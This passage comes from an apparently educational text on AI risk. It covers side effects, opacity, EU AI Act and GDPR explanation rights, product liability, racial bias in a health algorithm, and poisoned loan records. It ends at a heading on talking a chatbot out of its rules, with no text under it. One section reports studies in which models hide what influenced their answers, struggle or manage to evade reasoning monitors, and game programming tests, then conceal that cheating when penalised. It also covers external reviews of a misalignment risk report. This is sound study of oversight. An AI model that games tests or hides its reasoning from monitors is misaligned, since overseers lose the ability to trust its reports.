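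The comparison works only if the software does not affect the shops that are waiting. If employees who dislike their new schedules move to those shops, they fill vacancies there and distort the result. A similar problem arose with the Polish doctors, who worked both with and without AI. In such cases the organisation has to assign whole teams or towns to one group or the other, so that people in the comparison group have no contact with the system. Pricing software is especially difficult to test this way because one seller's program changes its competitors' prices.

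### Monitoring after release

Some side effects take years to develop or are too rare for a trial to detect. Medicine regulators face the same problem, because a medicine can cause a reaction that nobody had in its trial. So after approving a medicine, they collect reports of suspected reactions from doctors and patients and look for unusual patterns. They can then change the instructions or withdraw the product.

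An organisation that uses AI can do something similar by deciding in advance what to monitor. A police force would record how long emergency calls wait, and a hospital would regularly test how well its doctors work without AI. The organisation also needs to take these measurements before it introduces the system, or it will have nothing to compare the later results with.

Reports from individuals are less useful here than in medicine. A patient who develops a rash can connect it with a new pill, but a caller who waits two minutes longer for the police has no way of knowing that officers are checking a gunfire alert. People may never report gradual changes, so organisations also need statistics on the people the system affects, including those who never use it.

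### Is every side effect a gap in the specification?

One could object that side effects are not a separate kind of risk. If the robot's designers had written "do not break anything", the broken vase would be a functional failure. The late schedules would be one too if Starbucks had required two weeks' notice for every shift. On this view, a side effect results from a requirement that someone forgot to write down. Amodei and colleagues lend this view some support by tracing side effects to a wrong objective, as does the car standard ISO 21448, which also covers gaps in the specification.

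The objection is largely right about the vase, since the robot's designers would agree at once that they did not want it broken. The label can also change, because once a company adds a rule against a known side effect, the next occurrence is a functional failure. Chatbots that flatter their users raise the same question about unstated requirements.

Khlaaf warns that a system can do what its makers intended and still be unsafe, which is a reason to distinguish safety from meeting the specification. Engineers who treat them as the same have no reason to look for harm that the system does while meeting its specification. Khlaaf argues that this confusion has allowed AI developers to avoid responsibility for safety, and that even well-intentioned specifications will lead to unexplored harm.

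Writing a specification more carefully cannot prevent every side effect. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that any model of a complex environment is bound to leave something out. A specification is also incomplete, because the people who write it can only include effects they have thought of.

The objection also assumes that the people who write the specification would want to prevent the harm. Starbucks wanted lower labour costs and got them, so from its point of view the specification may have been complete. The employees who were harmed had no part in writing it. Neither did the drivers who pay more for petrol or the people in Chicago who wait for the police in their own cases. Adding these people's interests to a specification means deciding how much profit or convenience the owner should give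 up for them, which engineers can't do by correcting an oversight.

Functional failures and side effects also require different evidence to detect. Testers find a functional failure by comparing a system's output with its specification, whereas finding a side effect requires comparing people's lives with and without the system.

### Safeguards

When designers know about a side effect, they can often change the objective. A scheduling program can minimise labour costs on condition that every employee gets two weeks' notice of shifts and at least 20 hours a week. The program can also show managers how much these conditions add to the company's costs. Designers need to choose the conditions carefully. If the program has to give notice but may cancel shifts freely, it can publish too many shifts and cancel half of them.

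Another option is to limit the setting in which a system is used. A police force could send officers to gunfire alerts only when no urgent calls are waiting. Amodei and colleagues suggest keeping agents out of situations where they could easily do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. For office agents, this means restricting their tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two guard programs that run outside the model. Progent gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

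Switching AI off on some days doesn't always preserve doctors' skills. The Polish centres did this, and detection without AI still fell.

An organisation can also compensate the people who bear the costs. Suppose a late change of shift saves a shop €12 and costs the employee €20 in childcare. The program will make the change, although the shop and the employee together lose €8. If the shop has to pay the employee €20 for each late change, the program will make only changes that save more than that. Some American cities, including Seattle and New York, require certain employers to make such payments. This works where someone can identify the people affected and put a price on their loss, which is hard for an emergency call that the police answered too late.

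Sometimes the best decision is not to deploy a system, or to stop using it. Chicago switched off its ShotSpotter gunshot detection system in September 2024. A system is harder to withdraw once it is in use, because staff have changed their routines and may have lost skills. An impact assessment is therefore most useful before the organisation signs a contract.

### Fundamental-rights assessments under Article 27

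Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It covers the high-risk uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are products under Annex I, such as many medical devices.

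The assessment has to describe:

- how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harm they could suffer;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer must send the results to the national market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the people affected, but Article 27 does not require this. It also does not require a comparison group or measurements after the system goes into use, so a deployer can comply even if nobody checks its forecast.

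Hoffmann's three cases would probably all fall outside Article 27 if they happened in the EU. A coffee chain is a private employer and does not provide a public service. A police force is a public body, but the Act's list of high-risk uses in law enforcement does not mention gunfire detectors. The Act does not list product search as a high-risk use either, although Amazon must assess certain risks of its recommendation systems under the Digital Services Act.

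## Risks that come from opacity

Whether a system is opaque depends on who needs to understand it. A bank's credit model may be clear to the programmer who built it but opaque to the rejected applicant, the clerk who passed on the decision and the regulator who receives the complaint.

### Three sources and their remedies

In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Burrell (2016) traces opacity to three sources: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the scale and form of learned models. Suppose Anna applies for an €8,000 loan, and the bank refuses because of a score from an AI system it bought from a supplier.

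Anna asks how the system works, and the supplier replies that this is a trade secret. The supplier wants to keep competitors from copying the model and may also fear that applicants will learn to cheat it. A law or a contract could force the supplier to disclose how the system works, at least to an auditor.

Even if the supplier then publishes everything, Anna is no better off, because she can't read program code. She needs training, or more realistically an adviser or journalist who can read the code for her.

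The expert she finds may also be unable to explain the decision. The model combines 2,000 facts about each applicant through millions of learned numbers, and no single number corresponds to a reason a person would recognise. Burrell gives a smaller example, a spam filter that assigns each word a weight. Some of the words with the largest weights are unsurprising, such as "click" and "dollar", but another is "our". Anyone can look up these weights, but even together they don't give the kind of reason a person would have for distrusting an email.

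| Source of opacity | Remedy | What the remedy does not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Disclosure to the public or an auditor | The reader may not understand what the supplier discloses |
| Lack of expertise | Training, or an expert who acts for the person affected | The expert still needs access |
| Scale and form of the model | A simpler model, or tests of how the model behaves | A supplier can keep a simple model secret too |

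A remedy for opacity achieves little if it addresses the wrong source. Publishing the weights of a huge neural network doesn't give Anna a reason for the decision, because the network is too complex for her to understand from its weights. A three-line formula doesn't give her one either if the supplier keeps it secret.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) gave a stricter definition, originally for computer simulations, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process that matter for knowing its result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the person's nature. If a model performs ten billion multiplications for one answer, a person checking one per second would need about 317 years to check them all.

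By this standard, almost any large computation, even an ordinary payroll run, is opaque to everyone. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which makes the idea more useful for assessing risk. Anna doesn't need to follow all ten billion steps, and may only need to know whether the bank confused her with another customer of the same name.

In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that standard accounts place too much weight on the limits of the people involved, such as missing skills, and that some opacity in machine learning has other causes. If so, more training for inspectors will not remove that opacity.

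### Is opacity a risk of its own?

The case for listing opacity beside attacks, functional failures and side effects has four premises:

1. Opacity hides the other kinds of risk, so they last longer and do more damage.
2. Opacity stops people from contesting decisions about them, which wrongs them even when the decision is correct.
3. Opacity stops courts and regulators from establishing who is responsible, so victims receive no compensation and careless companies have little reason to improve.
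4. If a condition leads to harm that the other kinds of risk would not have caused, it is a risk of its own.

The conclusion follows if the fourth premise holds and at least one of the other premises describes a harm that opacity adds. The usual objection is that none of them does. Objectors argue that an opaque system hurts nobody if it is accurate, secure and free of side effects, and that when an opaque system does hurt someone, the cause is an attack, a defect or an unwanted effect. In their view, opacity only makes people less certain how large those three risks are, so it should be treated as uncertainty about them rather than as a fourth kind of risk.

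The objection succeeds against the premise about hiding. Opacity's tendency to hide risks is a strong reason to reduce it, but not a good reason to give it a separate entry. Suppose a defect makes the bank refuse ten creditworthy applicants a week. If the staff can see how the model reaches its scores, they notice after four weeks, when the bank has refused 40 people. Otherwise they notice after a year, when it has refused 520. The extra 480 refusals matter a great deal, but the defect caused all of them. An assessor who listed them under both functional failure and opacity would count the same harm twice. The same reasoning applies to the benefits algorithm in Arkansas, whose errors were discovered only when a lawsuit forced an inspection.

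### The Houston teachers

A case from Texas tests the premise about contesting decisions. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compared pupils' actual progress with the progress predicted from their earlier test results. The district used the scores in decisions about bonuses and dismissals. According to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage, SAS kept its equations, source code and decision rules as trade secrets, and the district never audited the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores.

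Seven teachers and their union sued the Houston Independent School District in 2014. The judge's opinion, *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017), describes a conflict between the secrecy of commercial algorithms and the constitutional right to due process. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

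The judge rejected the teachers' claim that the method was too irrational for a public employer to use, but allowed their other claim, that they had no fair way to check their scores, to go to trial. The judge therefore treated the inability to check a score separately from the quality of the scoring. The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss anyone based on a value-added score that the teacher cannot independently test or challenge.

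Opacity can harm people even when the decisions about them are correct, so wrong decisions are not the only reason people need a fair procedure. A Houston teacher with a correct low score had no way to learn what had lowered it or what to do differently, and she might have lost her job without being able to check that the reason was real. American law gives this some weight. The Supreme Court held in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978) that people denied a fair procedure can claim nominal damages even if the decision against them was justified.

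Someone who counts only material losses can still deny that this is harm. But the premise holds for anyone who thinks a public body owes people reasons when it takes their job, and the argument needs only one of its premises to hold.

The premise about responsibility is partly right. A patient injured by a defective system was harmed by a functional failure. If she then loses in court because no expert can show how the system caused the injury, she suffers a second loss, which does come from opacity. But this second loss also depends on the law. She gets no compensation from a court that makes her prove the defect, but she may get it from one that presumes a defect and lets the manufacturer disprove it, even though the system is equally opaque in both courts.

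### Should important decisions rest only on models people can understand?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that companies should replace black box models with models simple enough to serve as their own explanations. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to comprehend. Many companies keep the black box and add a second model that produces explanations of it.

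For example, the bank could use a scorecard that gives 20 points for two years in the same job, 25 for a year without missed payments and 15 for debts below a third of income. The bank approves anyone with at least 40 points. Anna gets 20 for her job and 15 for her debts, a total of 35, so the bank refuses her loan. She can see that the reason was a missed payment, check whether she really missed one, and dispute it if she did not.

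Rudin argues against explaining black-box models. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. Any less accurate explanation is wrong in some cases, and the person reading it can't tell whether her own case is one of them.

An explanation can also predict a model's output well and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model that included race and imitated COMPAS's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the simpler model could have fitted the scores even if COMPAS never used race directly. Imitating the scores therefore can't establish how COMPAS produces them, though this doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

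A saliency map is meant to explain an image classifier's answer by highlighting the parts of the picture that mattered for it. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps must have reflected the outlines in the picture more than anything the network had learned.

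Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables whose columns mean something. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%, and the team gained far more by reading its models to find and fix problems in the data. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and nobody can tell from the score whether the error affected it.

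This evidence is good for credit, bail and similar decisions, but weaker for images and free text. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning performs much better in computer vision, although such models can include some interpretable structure without losing accuracy. A large language model is also far better at summarising a patient's file than any set of rules that a person could read.

### The case for relying on proven accuracy

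London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it helps. Doctors who had a plausible theory of how a treatment works have often harmed their patients. London concludes that doctors should ask for careful evidence that an AI system is accurate in the use at hand, and that demanding an explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate tool.

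Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of when trust in opaque algorithms is justified, which they call computational reliabilism. Under this theory, people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it is correct most of the time. They don't need to know its inner steps, and can judge its reliability from indicators such as validation tests, expert opinion and a record of past successes and failures. Durán and Jongsma add that being justified in believing a result doesn't settle what a doctor ought to do about it.

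In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept part of this but doubt that the two questions can be separated so neatly in medicine. In a reply to their critics, Durán and Jongsma report that the most common worry was whether reliability can replace transparency.

Accuracy figures can miss dangerous patterns in a model, as a pneumonia study described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) shows. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death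 rate. A hospital that treated them as low-risk would have withdrawn that care. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not check.

No test on the old records would have exposed this problem, since the rule made predictions on those records more accurate. A trial with real patients would have exposed it, as London could reply, but only after putting the patients with asthma at risk. A doctor could find the problem without that risk by reading the rule-based model.

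Proving that a system is accurate also requires observing the outcomes. A bank sees whether the people it approved repay their loans but not whether the people it refused would have, so it has the least evidence about the group most likely to complain. Epic gave hospitals that bought its sepsis model an accuracy figure that turned out to be far too high at the University of Michigan.

The dispute can be partly resolved by asking who needs the explanation and for what. A doctor choosing between two tools for reading scans can reasonably pick the one that did better in a good trial. But Anna can't use such a trial to contest her refusal. Even if the bank's system is right 95% of the time, she doesn't know whether her case is among the 5% it gets wrong, or whether the missed payment on her record belongs to somebody else.

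### Do explanations help the people who read them?

Explanations are supposed to help people accept an AI system's good advice and reject its bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with people who judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school admission questions. The researchers chose an AI system about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. The system's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

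Doctors did somewhat better in an experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The researchers asked 457 American clinicians to use written cases and X-rays to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some cases included predictions from an AI system that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some predictions came with a picture showing which areas of the X-ray the system had relied on. For the biased system, these areas could be plainly irrelevant. Without AI predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

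| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Normal AI predictions | +2.9 |
| Normal AI predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased AI predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased AI predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations should have warned the clinicians about the bias, but with them the clinicians regained only about two of the eleven points they had lost, a difference that could be due to chance.

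Simple models don't guarantee better judgement. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see the workings of a model with only two inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. This counts against the hope of many supporters of simple models that people will catch errors they can see.

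The results are less discouraging when an explanation makes an answer quick to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI system that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. In hard mazes, where answers took a lot of work to check unaided, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when an explanation made checking easier. In easy mazes, the explanation made little difference. Anna could similarly check an explanation that cites the missed payment of 3 March against her bank statement, while a chart of the 20 most influential variables would give her nothing to check.

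*Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in an AI system, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how they are presented. It also warns that popular explanation methods describe what influenced a model's prediction but do not establish a biological cause. For example, a system may rely heavily on a blood value that plays no part in causing the patient's illness.

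### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can serve as the explanation that other AI systems lack, but only if they reflect what actually led to the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated it with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B. If the model changed its answer to B, the hint had very probably influenced it. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have found a plausible argument for B and no sign of the hint's influence.

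A model can easily use hints like these without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that were too hard to solve without intermediate steps. The models had to write out the important steps, and they had trouble hiding them from a monitoring program unless they received a lot of help. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when the model needs it to reach the answer, and it becomes weaker evidence as models learn to solve harder problems without it.

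Developers can train a model in ways that make its reasoning less useful as evidence of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, such as by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised the model in training for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it kept cheating but mentioned it much less in its reasoning.

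Someone investigating a harmful decision should therefore treat the AI's written reasoning like a statement from an unreliable witness. An admission in it is valuable evidence, but finding nothing suspicious reveals little about what influenced the answer.

### What outsiders could see at Anthropic

Outsiders often have to judge an AI system without seeing it. In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed the AI company Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was unlikely as of July 2026. The review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal risk report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report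 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read only the public version would have viewed it too favourably. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

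METR had much better access for a second assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing. It added that much of the removed evidence could be read in more than one way. Readers therefore could not check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it.

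Giving an evaluator better access reduces opacity only for the evaluator, and everyone else still has to rely on their judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop this way. Companies do not yet make structured claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra also argues that even if Anthropic published every file, experts would still disagree about what the files show.

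### How to assess opacity

An organisation can test whether an outsider could reconstruct its decisions. It picks 20 past decisions at random and gives an independent expert the records it would hand over after a complaint. The expert tries to establish what information the system received, which version was running, what it produced and whether a person changed the result. She then runs the same version on the same information and checks whether the output matches. If she succeeds in only 12 of the 20 cases, the organisation will probably be unable to answer a large share of serious complaints. In the Houston district, an expert could not have reconstructed the decision for any teacher.

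The bank may be able to repeat a decision without understanding it, so a second test covers the system's explanations. The bank shows one group the system's decisions about some applicants with explanations, and another group only the decisions. Both groups then predict what the system will decide about new applicants. If the group with explanations is right 71% of the time and the other group 70%, the explanations convey almost nothing about how the system works.

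Assessors can also test an explanation by changing the factor it names. If the bank tells Anna that a missed payment decided her case, assessors can delete the missed payment from a copy of her file and run the system again. If the system still refuses her, the explanation was incomplete or wrong. This test works even if the model is secret, as long as the supplier allows queries.

Overall agreement between an explanation and a model is a poor measure of the explanation's quality. Suppose the bank refuses 100 of every 1,000 applicants. A useless explanation model that predicts approval for everybody agrees with the bank's model 90% of the time, but is wrong about all 100 refused applicants, who are the people likely to ask for reasons. Assessors should measure agreement separately for refusals and for any group that the system might treat differently.

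### Safeguards

Opacity is easiest to deal with before anyone chooses a model. The bank can build a scorecard alongside the complex model and compare them on the same applicants. If the complex model makes 80 mistakes per 1,000 applicants and the scorecard makes 83, the bank can choose the scorecard and give every applicant a reason she can check, while making only three more mistakes. If the scorecard makes 160, the choice is much harder, and the bank may do better to keep the complex model and put more effort into testing it.

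Logs help with nearly every kind of investigation. A useful log contains the system's inputs, its output, the version in use and any change a person made afterwards. For a language model, it should also include the full instructions and every document the model used. Logs can show, for example, that the model received the wrong customer's file, which is often what the person complaining needs to know, but they can't show why the model gave a particular answer.

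Buyers can learn from documentation what a system is for and where it performs badly. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short standard document that includes a model's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. With such a document for a warning system, a hospital might have noticed that nobody had tested the system on patients who take beta-blockers. Documentation is only as reliable as the supplier who writes it, so the buyer should be able to have someone check it.

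Audit access deals with secrecy without making everything public. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, inspect the model on the supplier's premises and publish only the findings. This protects trade secrets and avoids giving attackers details they could use. The buyer should write the right to an audit into the contract, because a supplier has little reason to grant it after something has gone wrong. The confidentiality agreement should let the auditor disclose that the supplier withheld evidence, as METR's agreement did.

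People affected by a decision need to be able to request reasons they can act on. American law has required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, so this can be done on a large scale. The reasons should name facts that applicants can check, and someone with the power to change the decision should read their response. If that reviewer simply defers to the machine, as may happen, the right to a review does little to protect them.

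### Transparency duties and the right to an explanation in EU law

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, and explain how to collect and interpret its logs. Where applicable, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and any features that help to explain its output. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically.

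These duties serve the organisation that uses the system, while Article 86 gives a right to the people the system affects. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, an affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and only where other EU law does not already provide it. So a patient could not use it to ask about a warning system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

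Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, which may have bought a system that it doesn't understand. Article 13 requires the provider to supply information about features that explain the output only where applicable, so a bank could owe Anna an explanation even though its supplier never gave it the information needed to provide one.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was actually good, so she had good reason to wonder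 why she was refused.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not use it. The agency might instead tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

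The judgment also limits companies' use of trade secrecy to avoid explaining a decision. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Under such a rule, SAS could not have ended the Houston dispute just by declaring its equations confidential. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) discusses what the judgment means for companies that make automated decisions.

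The ruling deals well with secrecy and lack of expertise, but less well with the scale and form of learned models. A company can rerun its model to find out which changes to a customer's data would have altered her result, but it may find thousands. It then has to choose which to tell her about, and it could choose the least embarrassing one.

### When a court may presume a defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers people harmed by defective products, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

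If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

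Another presumption applies when the technology is so complex that, even after disclosure, a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link. If she can show that the defect or the link is likely, the court must presume it. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the usual dose of a drug and the patient's kidneys fail. Her lawyer can show that the recommendation was far outside normal practice and that such a dose typically damages kidneys, without having to show which of the model's parameters produced the recommendation.

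The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by using its logs to show that a nurse typed the wrong weight. This is difficult for a manufacturer that kept no logs and can't explain its own model. In such cases, opacity puts the manufacturer, which could have reduced it, at a disadvantage instead of the patient.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover the loss of a job or the refusal of a loan, so neither Anna nor a dismissed teacher could rely on it.

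## Cases that fit more than one kind, or none

A court that presumes a defect can award damages without finding out exactly what went wrong, but preventing a repeat requires knowing more. Real cases rarely fit one kind of risk as neatly as the four events in the hypothetical hospital did.

### A procedure for classifying a case

An investigator can turn the questions about interference, specification and knowledge into a procedure with six steps:

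1. Decide what counts as the system: the model, the whole product, or the product together with the people who work with it. Write down whose specification applies.
2. Ask whether anyone deliberately interfered with the system, its data or its surroundings to make it misbehave, leak or stop. If so, the case is an attack.
3. Ask whether anyone used a working system to harm others, which is misuse, or built it for that purpose, which Hoffmann calls harm by design. Neither belongs to the four kinds.
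4. Ask whether the system fell short of its specification under its operating conditions, with nobody interfering. If so, the case is a functional failure.
5. If the system met its specification and still did harm that nobody wanted, the case is a side effect.
6. Wherever nobody can find out the answer, record opacity and note which missing fact would settle the matter.

The investigator should go through all the steps even after answering yes to one, because a case can have several causes. Interference comes early in the list because an attacker can make a sound system look faulty. Engineers who begin with the specification might spend weeks retraining a model while the intruder still has access to its data.

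### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients to examine one widely used algorithm. The algorithm gave every patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

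At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs, and it predicted them about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had more trouble getting care, so an accurate forecast of their costs understated their needs. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the share of Black patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

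If the specification was to predict costs, the algorithm met it and the harm was a side effect, but if it was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, the algorithm failed. Obermeyer and colleagues give the stated goal as predicting complex health needs, so "functional failure" is the better label. Hoffmann also counts biased output as a failure. The manufacturer had some defence, though, because the programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also measured how well algorithms predicted costs when it compared the ten most widely used of this type.

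How a hospital classifies the problem affects which remedy it chooses. If it treats the problem as a side effect, it might keep the algorithm and rely on its doctors to correct the results. The doctors in the study corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. If they had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%.

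A hospital that sees the problem as a functional failure will ask for a different prediction target. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted total costs and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

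Buyers may not need much data to notice such a problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the AEquity method could identify the least biased target from a sample of 1,024 patients. More tests of how well the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, since it predicted them well.

### Corrupted records of unknown origin

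Suppose a bank finds that 300 of the 60,000 loan records it uses for training contain wrong repayment histories. A faulty transfer may have accidentally garbled them, or someone may have poisoned the data.

The checksum and authentication code that Lin and colleagues use to explain safety and security can help tell these apart. The bank would need to have stored each record with an authentication code, which depends on a secret key, and a checksum covering both the record and the code.

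| Checksum | Authentication code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does not match | Matches or not | Accidental damage |
| Matches | Does not match | Someone without the key changed the record and computed a new checksum |
| Matches | Matches | The record was already wrong when the bank stored it, or someone with the key changed it |

Random damage leaves a typical 32-bit checksum intact only about once in four billion cases, so a matching checksum with a wrong code is strong evidence of tampering. A wrong checksum is weaker evidence of an accident, because an attacker can leave it wrong on purpose.

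If both values match, the bank still can't distinguish a clerk's typing errors from a bribed employee's changes, so it has to look at the errors themselves. Suppose all 300 favour customers of the same loan broker. Before seeing this, the bank thought mistakes were 50 times as likely as fraud. It would expect such a pattern in one of every 1,000 cases of mistakes and in half of all frauds. The odds of fraud are then

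(1/50) × (0.5/0.001) = 10 to 1.

These inputs are guesses, but even if the result is ten times too high, fraud is as likely as a mistake.

After a mistake, the bank corrects the records, fixes the procedure that let the errors in, and retrains the model. After poisoning, it also has to preserve evidence, withdraw access rights, look for other altered records, and test the model for hidden triggers. While the cause is unknown, the bank should respond as if it were an attack, because it loses only a few days' work if the cause turns out to be a typing error. It should start with whatever can't wait, such as copying access logs before the system overwrites them.

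### Talking a chatbot out of its rules

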